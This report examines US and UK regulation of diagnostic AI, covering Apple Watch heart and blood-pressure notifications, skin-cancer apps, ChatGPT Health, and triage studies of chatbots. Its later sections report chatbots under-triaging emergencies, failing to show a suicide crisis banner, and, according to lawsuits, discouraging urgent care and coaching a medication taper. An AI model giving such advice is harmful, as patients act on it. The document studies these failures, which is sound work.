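In the guardrailed AMIE study, the reviewing physician was to remain accountable for the diagnosis and plan. This rule is fairly clear because she reads the case and decides whether to send the message. Accountability is less clear for UpDoc, where a harmful dose could come from the clinician's plan, but also from things the clinician doesn't control: a fault in the algorithm, a misheard number or a patient entering the wrong reading.

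*A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, by the law firm McGuireWoods, advises health care providers to define where the software may act alone and when a physician has to step in. It also recommends deciding how to document oversight, and checking malpractice insurance and supplier contracts. FDA clearance therefore leaves providers and companies to settle much of the liability between themselves.

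At the November meeting, Jacobson thought that developers should bear most of the responsibility when a tool directly causes harm. Andrew Trister of Verily, a health technology company, observed that the organisations deploying the tools usually carry the liability, because technology companies have no equivalent of malpractice insurance. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen feared that a company could use FDA authorisation to protect itself from lawsuits by patients.

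Chase Chick, who runs the AI company Gray Sky AI, preferred to rely on licensed professionals, who already have legal duties and can lose their licences. Each patient would then have someone to hold responsible. However, the threat of losing her licence would not give a counsellor more time to read conversations, and it would be unfair to blame her for one she had no practical chance to read.

### One clinician and thousands of conversations

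Omer Liran, a committee member, asked Chick what would stop a company with a million users from employing one mental health professional and claiming to meet the rule. Chick said a company should have enough licence holders for its volume of customers, but did not propose a number. Another member, the psychiatrist John Torous, warned of "tokenism", in which one provider watches a dashboard covering five million patients, according to the FDA's transcript.

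Suppose a company runs a therapy chatbot that holds 3,000 conversations a day, and names one psychiatrist to supervise them all. If she read every conversation in an eight-hour day, she would have less than ten seconds for each. The company therefore shows her only the conversations its software flags as dangerous.

Suppose that 30 of the 3,000 conversations involve real danger, and that the software flags 90% of these and 5% of the rest:

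| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 27 | about 149 | about 176 |
| Not flagged | 3 | about 2,821 | about 2,824 |

The psychiatrist now has under three minutes per alert to read the conversation, decide what to do and perhaps call the patient. Most of the alerts are false, so she may learn to dismiss them quickly. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the committee that people often ignore frequent alerts.

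The software fails to flag three dangerous conversations a day, so she never sees them. She could also read a random sample of unflagged conversations, but reading 20 a day would give her only about a 2% chance of finding one of the three. Sampling is better for finding general faults in the software than for protecting a particular patient. Hiring more psychiatrists would allow more time for each alert, but it would not help the three patients unless somebody also read unflagged conversations.

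A clinician could supervise many patients through UpDoc if she had set a suitable plan for each of them and could answer the alerts, because the plan limits every dose even when she is not watching. If she approved the same default plan for thousands of patients without considering their records, the company would in effect have chosen the doses prescribed under her name.

The therapy chatbot has no comparable plan, since nobody can write down in advance everything it may say to a depressed patient. If the psychiatrist has set no limits for her patients, she supervises only the conversations she has time to read. Patients whose conversations she doesn't read are using the chatbot unsupervised, even if the company's website names her as their clinician.

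## Unsupervised patient use

Regulators have authorised some diagnostic AI tools for patients to use on their own, such as a watch that warns its wearer of a possible heart-rhythm disorder. Other tools reach patients without any such review. For example, a general chatbot will discuss chest pain with anyone who asks, although its maker says it is not intended for diagnosis.

The authorised tools are narrow. The best-known ones run on watches, and each looks for a single condition.

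### Heart-rhythm notifications

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, and people can have it without noticing. In September 2018 the FDA authorised two over-the-counter Apple Watch features that look for it.

One watch feature checks for irregular heart rhythms in the background. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature*, the watch shines green light into the wrist to detect each pulse and records about a minute of heartbeats roughly every four hours. If five of six consecutive recordings within 48 hours look irregular, the wearer gets a notification and a suggestion to seek medical care. The wearer cannot request a check or see the result of a single recording.

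The other feature, the ECG app, works on request. The wearer holds a finger on the crown for 30 seconds while the watch records the heart's electrical activity. The app then reports atrial fibrillation, a normal rhythm or an inconclusive result.

The FDA's (2018) order on the background feature created a new type of over-the-counter device, whose definition ends "This device is not intended to provide a diagnosis." The feature is not for people under 22, on whom Apple had not tested it, or for anyone already diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. One risk the FDA listed was that users might stop or change treatment for a chronic heart condition because of the watch's results. Excluding people with diagnosed atrial fibrillation keeps out many who are receiving such treatment.

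The FDA also worried that someone with a fluttering chest and light-headedness might stay at home because the watch had not alerted them. The wording of the permitted use therefore states that a user who receives no notification may still have a disease.

A warning like this works only if people understand it. As a condition of sale, the FDA therefore requires the maker to show that users can operate the feature from the label alone, interpret its output correctly and recognise when to seek care. In effect, the maker must test by experiment whether a layperson can follow the directions safely, which is the legal standard for over-the-counter sale.

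Apple's experiment had 37 participants, who set up the app, waited about an hour and then answered questions in a simulated home. All but one said that a lack of notifications would not affect their medical decisions, and all 35 who were asked about acute symptoms said they would not cut back on care. With only 35 people, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%. The participants were also predicting their own behavior about an hour after reading the instructions, which is weak evidence of what a frightened person does a year later.

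### How accurate the rhythm features are

The evidence for the first background feature was thin. In Apple's study, 226 people who had already received a notification wore a heart monitor for about a week. Of the single recordings that the software classified as irregular, 66.6% matched atrial fibrillation on the monitor, which fell short of the goal Apple had set in advance. The FDA authorised the feature anyway, citing secondary results. Among the 57 people who got another notification during the week, the notification was correct for 78.9%.

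That study could not measure sensitivity because it included no one the watch had failed to notify. Apple reported the sensitivity of a second version three years later. The table gives the accuracy reported in FDA records for each feature, including the 2025 blood-pressure notification.

| Apple Watch feature | Sensitivity | Specificity | Basis for the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm notification, 2018 | Not reported | Not reported | 226 people who had already had a notification |
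| ECG app, 2018 | 98.3% | 99.6% | Readable, classifiable recordings only |
| Rhythm notification 2.0, 2021 | 88.6% | 99.3% | 432 people with and without atrial fibrillation |
| Hypertension notification, 2025 | 41.2% | 92.3% | 1,863 people with no diagnosis of hypertension |

The ECG app's figures make it look better than it is because the main analysis left out every recording that the app could not read or classify, including those with a heart rate above 120 or below 50, according to the summary on Innolitics. A user with a racing heart may get no result, which is safer than a wrong one but not what a reader would expect from the 98.3% figure. The figures also come from a group in which about half the participants were in atrial fibrillation when they enrolled.

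Innolitics' *IRNF App* reports that the second version of the background feature identified 124 of 140 people with atrial fibrillation and wrongly notified two of 292 without it. Suppose that 10,000 people wear the watch and 100 of them have undiagnosed atrial fibrillation. At these rates, the watch would notify about 89 of the 100 and about 70 of the others, so more than half of its warnings would be correct. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on only two false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate were 2%, fewer than a third of the warnings would be correct.

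A false alarm also does fairly little harm here, because a doctor can follow it up with noninvasive tests such as a standard electrocardiogram or a monitor worn for some days. Samsung's watch software now has a notification similar to Apple's. According to its indications for use in the FDA's files, it is also available over the counter for adults aged 22 and over, and it suggests that the user record an electrocardiogram next.

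### A blood-pressure notification that misses most cases

In September 2025 the FDA cleared a feature that checks 30 days of pulse data for signs of hypertension, or high blood pressure. It does not measure blood pressure. According to the FDA's record (2025), the feature is for adults aged 22 and over who have never been diagnosed with hypertension. It is not for use during pregnancy or for checking whether treatment is working.

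Its sensitivity of 41.2% means that it misses most people with the condition. For stage 2 hypertension, the more severe form, sensitivity is 53.7%. The PMDA, Japan's device regulator, reports that Apple's goals before the trial were 30% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

The trial's own figures show what a notification, or its absence, is worth. About 31.4% of the participants had hypertension, so in a group of 1,000 similar people:

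| | Hypertension | No hypertension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified | 129 | 53 | 182 |
| Not notified | 185 | 633 | 818 |

A notification raises the chance that a user has hypertension from 31% to about 71%, which is a good reason to buy a blood-pressure cuff. The absence of a notification lowers it only to about 23%, so the statement that users without one may still have hypertension is accurate, and the product would be dangerous without it.

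The case for allowing such a tool is that the people it misses are no worse off than before, because they did not know about their high blood pressure then either. This holds only if they do not take the absence of an alert as reassurance. The tool runs in the background, so wearers never request a check or receive a negative result, which makes this mistake less likely. The ECG app lacks this protection because it tells users when a recording shows no signs of atrial fibrillation.

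False alarms build up over time. Apple's two-year study of six 30-day periods found a long-term specificity of 86.4%, so about 14% of healthy wearers had at least one false notification. If each period carried an independent 7.7% chance of one, the share would have been about 38% (1 − 0.923⁶). The errors therefore seem to fall repeatedly on the same people, mostly in the first month. After adjustment for other differences, the feature's sensitivity was about 31% lower in people under 60 than in older people, and younger people are less likely to already have a doctor checking their blood pressure.

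A product for lay users cannot normally rely on the clearance of one for professionals, but Apple relied on the clearance of Viz HCM, a prescription program that hospital clinicians use to look for a disease of the heart muscle in full electrocardiograms. The FDA accepted Apple's argument that both products flag one possible cardiovascular condition for further testing, and that the change from clinicians to lay users was not a new intended use.

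The wording of a device type can therefore determine whether the public ever gets a version. The type that covers Viz HCM is called "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software", which describes a function without specifying who uses it. The definitions of both types of skin-lesion analyser specify use by physicians, so the maker of a public mole classifier could not follow Apple's path.

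### What the FDA's advisers wanted from a skin app

Unsupervised use is hardest to decide on for skin, because catching a melanoma early has such a large benefit. *Introduction and Panel Overview* (Chen and Bai, 2022), a set of slides FDA staff presented to an advisory panel on 28 July 2022, gives a five-year survival rate of 99% for melanoma found before it spreads and 32% once it has reached distant parts of the body. Access to specialists is limited, and a phone app could reach people who would otherwise wait to see one.

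In the same slides, the staff explained why lay use worried the agency. A doctor combines a tool's output with an examination and the patient's history, but the staff expected laypeople to take the output at face value. "Devices for lay users will always be standalone," they wrote. They had no data on how well Americans without medical training judge their own skin, and assumed that such people have little or no ability to do it.

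FDA staff proposed a minimum sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 70% for melanoma, and 80% for both measures in the two more common skin cancers. They proposed the same figures for tools that support a doctor and tools used alone, then asked whether the figures should depend on the user. The panel preferred stricter standards for standalone tools and, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary General and Plastic Surgery Devices Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022), agreed that the risks of false negatives are very high.

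Only some members offered numbers or methods. In the FDA's transcript, Alam asked for a sensitivity of at least 95% and a specificity of 80% to 90% for lay devices. He admitted that the numbers were somewhat arbitrary but saw no better basis, because nobody knows the baseline that a lay user's accuracy should improve on. He thought a device should be more than marginally better than a confused person examining his own skin.

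The staff's proposal for melanoma happens to match the invented accuracy of the mole classifier. Applied to 10,000 moles photographed by the public, ten of them melanomas, the different standards give:

| Accuracy | Harmless moles flagged | Share of flagged moles that are melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| FDA staff's proposal (90% sensitivity, 70% specificity) | 2,997 | about 1 in 334 |
| Alam's lower bound (95%, 80%) | 1,998 | about 1 in 211 |
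| Alam's upper bound (95%, 90%) | 999 | about 1 in 106 |

Even the strictest of these would send about a hundred people to a dermatologist for each melanoma found. Skates, another member, suggested a different yardstick. He wanted the FDA to work out the balance of benefit and risk that dermatologists achieve in practice, and to hold devices for family doctors and patients to roughly the same balance. On a simple reading, this is far more demanding. In the earlier example, the dermatologist's tool flagged three harmless moles for each melanoma. To keep that ratio among the public's moles, the app could flag only 27 of 9,990 harmless ones:

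1 − 27 ÷ 9,990 ≈ 99.7% specificity

Rotemberg doubted that fixed thresholds would be enough and preferred a prospective study in the setting where people would use the tool. Ballman proposed measuring the benefit directly by checking whether the app increased the number of melanomas diagnosed. She also expected many nervous people to visit a dermatologist simply because an app had told them to.

Alam also warned that a company might ask for an easier test by claiming that its app only identifies "suspicious" spots and does not detect melanoma. He expected every company to do this and then advertise FDA approval, leaving the public unable to tell the difference between the two claims. The watch features also make the weaker kind of claim, flagging "possible" hypertension and leaving the diagnosis to others. Users can check for hypertension at home with a blood-pressure cuff, but checking a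 suspicious mole may require a biopsy, which is more invasive.

### Why DermaSensor went to doctors

Eighteen months later, the best available evidence, which was for DermaSensor, fell far short of these standards. The device's sensitivity of 95.5% would have satisfied Alam, but its specificity of 20.7% was well below every figure the panel had considered, including the one FDA staff had proposed for doctors' tools. If it performed the same way on the public's 10,000 moles, it would flag about 7,900 harmless ones.

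The FDA accepted that figure for family doctors, who use the device only on lesions they already find suspicious. According to the decision summary in Innolitics' *DermaSensor*, doctors' sensitivity for skin cancer rose from 82.0% to 91.4% when they saw the device's result in one of the maker's studies, and from 80.5% to 86.3% in a separate study of pigmented lesions. There is no equivalent result for people examining themselves.

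The instructions would also be hard to follow at home. DermaSensor is only for patients aged 40 and over, and only to check for melanoma and the two most common other skin cancers. It must not be used on scars, sunburn, ears, palms, soles or the skin under nails, or within a centimetre of the eye. Some melanomas grow on palms and soles, so a person who ignored these limits could get a negative result on a part of the body where the maker had not tested the device. The device displays a negative result as "Monitor", which a doctor would take as advice to keep watching but a worried patient might take as the all-clear.

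By March 2026, the FDA had still not authorised any such app for the public. The public can buy a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier that may also store pictures, because the person using it makes the judgment. A person can also send the picture to a general chatbot and ask what it shows.

### The 2026 wellness policy

The FDA chooses not to regulate *general wellness* products, which fall between authorised devices and chatbots. Its policy covers products that are intended only for a healthy lifestyle and pose little risk. The agency revised the policy on 6 January 2026, the same day as its guidance on decision support.

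According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026), the revised guidance lets a wellness product estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen, glucose or heart-rate variability, as long as it does not pierce the skin. If its numbers look like the ones doctors use, the maker should have testing or published research to support them. The product loses its exemption if its label, advertising or screens mention a specific disease, use clinical thresholds, guide treatment or claim to match a clinical device.

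A wellness product may suggest seeing a health professional when a reading deserves attention, as long as it does not name a condition or call the reading abnormal. Two hypothetical watches with the same sensor could therefore be regulated differently. If the first tells its wearer that she may have hypertension, its maker has to put it through FDA review. If the second shows her an estimated blood pressure of 150 over 95 and suggests that she talk to a professional, its maker may have no FDA requirements to meet, even though she gets more data with less help understanding it.

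The policy makes sense if the wearer takes the number to a doctor, but she can also type it into a chatbot, which will explain that 150 over 95 is high. Together, the two products would then have given her a diagnosis, even though each avoids making one and the FDA would have reviewed neither. The law firm notes that the policy doesn't specify how much validation is enough, so the number itself may be unreliable.

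### ChatGPT Health and the disclaimer

People commonly ask general chatbots about health. In January 2026, OpenAI said more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness, and it launched a separate product for them, ChatGPT Health. Users can upload their medical records, and the product is meant to explain test results and medical concepts and help them prepare for appointments.

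The exclusion for clinical decision support cannot cover ChatGPT Health, because its users are patients. The wellness policy also fits poorly, because explaining an abnormal blood test usually means naming a disease. The remaining basis for an exemption is the product's stated purpose. In its announcement, OpenAI described the product as a support for medical care and wrote, "It is not intended for diagnosis or treatment."

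In *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, published by the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that this should not be enough. They rely on the FDA's power to look beyond a company's stated purpose, including at how customers use the product. People will predictably ask about a lingering cough or a worrying blemish to save the time and expense of seeing a doctor, and OpenAI could design the product to refuse such questions. In their view, not doing so is a design choice, which makes diagnosis one of the uses OpenAI intends. A single diagnostic function would be enough to bring the product under the FDA's authority, whatever else it does.

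The regulation partly supports this argument, because its exception for known but unapproved uses mentions only health care providers. The argument is weak where it infers intent from a failure to prevent a use. By that reasoning, a search engine that answers questions about coughs would also be a medical device.

OpenAI in effect replies with the product's published purpose, which is to help people understand their own information and talk to their doctors, who still make the diagnosis. It could add that a textbook does not become a medical device because a reader uses it to self-diagnose. Martin and Peile answer the comparison with older sources such as WebMD by noting that a chatbot tailors its output to the records a user has uploaded. The difference is real and makes their case stronger against ChatGPT Health, which has a medical name and invites users to upload records, than against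 ordinary ChatGPT. Their argument does not depend on how often the answers are wrong, which researchers have tested separately.

Even if the argument succeeded, the FDA could choose not to enforce the device rules. If it did enforce them, it would have to say what OpenAI should prove.

### Purposes that do not stay fixed

Apple could state the sensitivity of its hypertension notification because the software answers one question. Apple also *locked* the model, which means the software does not keep learning from its users. It agreed with the FDA in advance on which changes it may make and how it will test them. A chatbot would need a separate sensitivity figure for each condition, and each figure would vary with how patients described their symptoms and with each new version of the model.

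Regulators in the United Kingdom have been working on the same problem. In February 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) held a workshop with companies, clinicians, patients and other specialists. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, a record of the discussion rather than agency policy, notes that the maker's intent does not always determine what a language model produces. A company can state a narrow purpose in good faith and still sell a program that goes beyond it.

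The participants found that the boundary depended on context. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is lifestyle advice for most people, but they thought it could become medical advice for a patient taking obesity medication. One of the workshop's cases was Nu, a health coach that the British company Numan built on a language model and offers as a wellness tool. Numan wanted Nu to explain users' blood tests. The participants could not find a clear rule for when such an explanation becomes a diagnosis. For example, telling a user that she has low iron might be information, while telling her that she is anaemic might be a diagnosis.

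They were inclined to allow "You may have this disease" and to treat "You have this disease" as medical advice. That distinction is doubtful for lay users. In its account of the law, the MHRA warns that an indicative diagnosis may count as a direct one when the user is a layperson, and in the United States "you may have hypertension" is the output of a regulated device. A chatbot could also add "may" to every sentence without changing what its users do.

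The participants agreed that a disclaimer is insufficient, and that what a product actually does should decide whether it is a medical device. They wanted technical barriers against use outside the tested purpose, but recognized that a regulated app that refuses to answer may lose users to a general chatbot that will. They proposed that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice altogether. This would protect patients, but it would also protect the market for regulated apps, which some of the participants made. It would also take answers away from people who have no doctor to ask, since no regulated app exists for most of their questions.

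### State laws on AI and licensed practice

Some US states have approached the problem through licensing. Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed health professional is giving the advice, and Nevada forbids companies to claim that their AI can provide mental health care. Illinois goes further for therapy. A licensed professional must be responsible for it and may use AI for support, but may not let AI conduct therapeutic conversations with clients by itself. Martin and Peile count more than 200 state laws on AI in 48 states, most of them narrow and concerned with transparency, consumer protection or children. The future of many is uncertain because President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that authorises the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers onerous. California's ban also doesn't stop a chatbot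 that identifies itself as software from telling a user that her mole looks harmless.

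## What happens when patients use diagnostic AI alone

The strongest evidence on unsupervised use comes from a randomised study led by researchers at Oxford. Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to work through medical scenarios as though they had fallen ill at home. They circulated the results in 2025 and published them in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

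### Members of the public with a chatbot

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, choosing among five options that ran from staying at home to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. In a survey afterwards, most of the control group said they had used a search engine or gone straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group produced 600 answers between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

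| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the best course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

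Participants with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action. About 43% of all choices were correct, compared with 20% for random guessing. The chatbot users were worse at naming a relevant condition: the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. With or without a chatbot, people tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

The study therefore found no evidence that people made worse decisions about seeking care with these chatbots than with a search engine and the NHS website. It also found no evidence that they made better ones, even though the models could answer most of the questions correctly.

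### Where the information was lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the full text of the scenario, and in about 69% when they had only what a participant told them. Fewer than 35% of the participants' final answers included one. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points when the models relied on participants' descriptions, and by at least 34 more between the models' suggestions and the participants' final answers.

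Part of the early loss came from what people left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only some of the important facts, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so a doctor taking a history asks about them.

The models also made mistakes. One recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line. Two participants described symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

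The later loss came when participants chose among the chatbot's suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 possible conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final answers contained 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. This supports the IMDRF's concern that untrained users may not recognise wrong output, although a few participants steered a chatbot away from an error.

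Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real people had. Their scores on each scenario also barely predicted how real people had scored on it. Developers often test medical chatbots on simulated patients because it is cheap, and this result suggests such tests make a product look safer than it is.

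The participants were not ill, and each earned £2.25. They had a complete description of the case, whereas a sick person has to notice the symptoms first. A frightened person might put more effort into the conversation or think less clearly. The study is therefore better evidence of where conversations go wrong than of how often they go wrong in real life.

All three models are now old. A newer model that asked better questions could recover much of the early loss, but the later loss also depends on the user. None of the tests of newer models described below had ordinary people use the model, so they cannot show whether the later loss has gone away.

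### ChatGPT Health's triage advice

Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing ChatGPT Health on 9 January 2026, two days after its launch (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). They wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine, and three physicians set the correct urgency for each. The researchers submitted every case in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to answer each with one of four letters, from A for "monitor at home" to D for "go to the emergency department".

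Half of the cases had a single correct level. The table gives the results for those cases, taken from the full tables that Ramaswamy and colleagues published with the study.

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | not possible | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
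| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | not possible |

ChatGPT Health over-triaged the mildest cases in 34% of responses when the case included test results and examination findings, and in 95% when it included only symptoms and history. The second figure is probably closer to what people at home would experience, because they seldom have laboratory results. Most of these errors were advice to make an appointment that the patient did not need, and none sent the patient to an emergency department.

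One case was a growing mole that might have been melanoma, and the correct advice was to see a doctor within weeks. ChatGPT Health gave that advice in 31 of 32 responses and was too cautious in the other. However, it worked from a written description instead of a photograph. The researchers also didn't test it on a harmless mole, so the result doesn't measure how often it raises false alarms.

The under-triaged emergencies attracted the most attention. All 33 misses involved either a worsening asthma attack (28 of them) or diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes. Each time, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Its responses often mentioned the warning signs but then discounted them, for example because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

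Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four emergencies with unmistakable symptoms: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 of these cases. Across all six conditions, it missed 33 of 192 emergencies, or about 17%. Neither this figure nor the 52% is a true error rate, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose. Together, the results suggest that ChatGPT Health recognised obvious emergencies but had trouble with ones that were still developing.

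Reassurance from friends or family affected responses only when two adjacent levels were both acceptable. In those cases, it raised the share of responses that departed from the usual answer from 3% to 13%, and nearly all of the changed answers were still acceptable. The patient's race and sex made no significant difference, but the numbers were too small to rule out an important effect.

ChatGPT Health can show a banner that links to a US crisis line, but the banner appeared for only four of the 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts that the researchers tested. In one case, a 27-year-old man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case listed only his symptoms, but in none of another 16 when it also included normal blood test results, which do not make suicide less likely.

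### Criticism of the test

In the referee reports that Nature Medicine published with the study, one referee pointed out that people with a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult ChatGPT Health. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that the product is available day and night and accepts urgent questions. A poll by the health research organisation KFF gives their reply some support. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing chatbots' triage advice, cites the poll's finding that 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

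Another referee objected that the 16 versions of each case barely changed the answers, so 960 responses amounted to far fewer than 960 separate tests. The referee also thought that the prompts did not resemble what a patient would write, and that forcing a choice among four letters might have distorted the advice.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested that last objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). They gave one version of each of the 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They varied whether the message kept the original wording or sounded like a patient, and whether the model had to answer with a letter or could answer freely. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted all the free answers into letters, and a doctor checked a sample.

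| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged | Correct across all 60 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 17% | 81.8% |
| Original | Free text | 35% | 80.6% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 50% | 78.7% |
| Patient's own style | Letter | 21% | 84.4% |

The share of missed emergencies ranged from 17% to 50%, although the medical facts stayed the same. The judging models had scored every free-text miss as "within 24–48 hours". In many of these answers, the advice was to see someone the same day and to go to the emergency department if a symptom or a home test got worse. The four-letter scale has no level for same-day care, so good advice could count as a miss.

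The correct answer for asthma was open to dispute. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that no experienced clinician would delay in these cases. The doctor who checked the replication disagreed about asthma, and thought a patient who could still speak in full sentences could reasonably see a doctor the same day. If that doctor is right, most of the misses in the original study were not errors.

The replication has its own weaknesses. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not use ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, and only one doctor checked the answers. They also acknowledge that a model may give different advice when it answers in prose, which would mean that the format affects the advice as well as its score. They did not test banners, so their criticism does not apply to the finding about suicide.

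The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. The free answers raise a different concern, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that about 60% of them made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report, such as a blood glucose reading. A doctor on the phone would wait for the reading, but a patient alone has to take it, understand it and go back to the right part of the advice. The Oxford participants often failed at simpler steps.

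### Models released later in 2026

The most useful test of newer models covers only lung and breathing problems, where ChatGPT Health had under-triaged most often. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 patients' questions to three chatbots through their ordinary websites in July 2026. A third of the questions described an emergency. Two respiratory physicians graded the chatbots' open-ended answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

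| Result | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable answers | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Answers with a major safety error | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Under-triage, all questions | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Under-triage, emergencies only | 8.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% |

ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four of the 50 emergencies. With so few cases, its true rate could be from about 2% to 19%. Even 19% is lower than the 52% from January, but the difference doesn't show progress because the cases, the scale and the form of the answers all differed. The comparison among the three chatbots is more reliable because they answered the same questions. A patient's risk seems to depend considerably on which chatbot she uses.

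Xiao and colleagues repeated every question about ten days later. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically consistent answers to 94% of the questions, and Grok 4.1 to 85%. Even with ChatGPT-5.5, the most consistent of the three, about one patient in 17 would have got materially different advice by asking on another day.

Users cannot easily identify bad answers by how confident a chatbot sounds. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) describes a test in which each chatbot rated its own confidence. The chatbots rated 23 psychiatric emergencies as less urgent than they were, and reported high confidence each time. They also reported high confidence in about 96% of all their answers, so the rating is nearly useless as a warning.

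These results also become outdated quickly. By October 2026, the free version of ChatGPT was running on a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, according to *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026). That study tested whether chatbots give in to a patient's mistaken belief about the diagnosis, but it used a language model as the patient, so it has the weakness that Bean and colleagues identified.

### Injuries and lawsuits

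Showing that a chatbot injured someone requires evidence that it gave the advice, that the person acted on it, and that the action caused the injury. The public record seldom includes all three.

The best-documented injury came from advice about diet, not from a diagnosis. In August 2025 doctors reported the case of a 60-year-old man who went to an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* reports that he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. For three months he had replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide bought online. He had *bromism*, or bromide poisoning, which was once much more common because doctors used bromide as a sedative.

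*After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide* reports that the man's blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. Bromide almost certainly made him ill, and he spent three weeks in hospital. ChatGPT's role is much less certain because the doctors never saw the conversation and relied on the patient's own account, given after his psychosis had eased. They could only infer from the dates that he had used ChatGPT-3.5 or GPT-4, as *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) also notes.

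The missing conversation matters because nobody knows whether he asked about chemistry or food. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so an answer that was correct for chemistry would have been dangerous as dietary advice. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticises headlines for sensationalising a less dramatic report. For *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, Live Science asked OpenAI about the case, and a spokesperson referred the reporter to the company's terms of service.

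Three lawsuits from 2026 make more direct accusations:

- **Delayed emergency care.** Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive in July. He says that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026). The suit also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, as CBS News reports in *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.
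- **Mental health treatment.** A man alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment and that he then suffered a mental health crisis, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.
- **Stopping a medicine.** The parents of a woman with epilepsy sued in October after her death. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, also covered the case.

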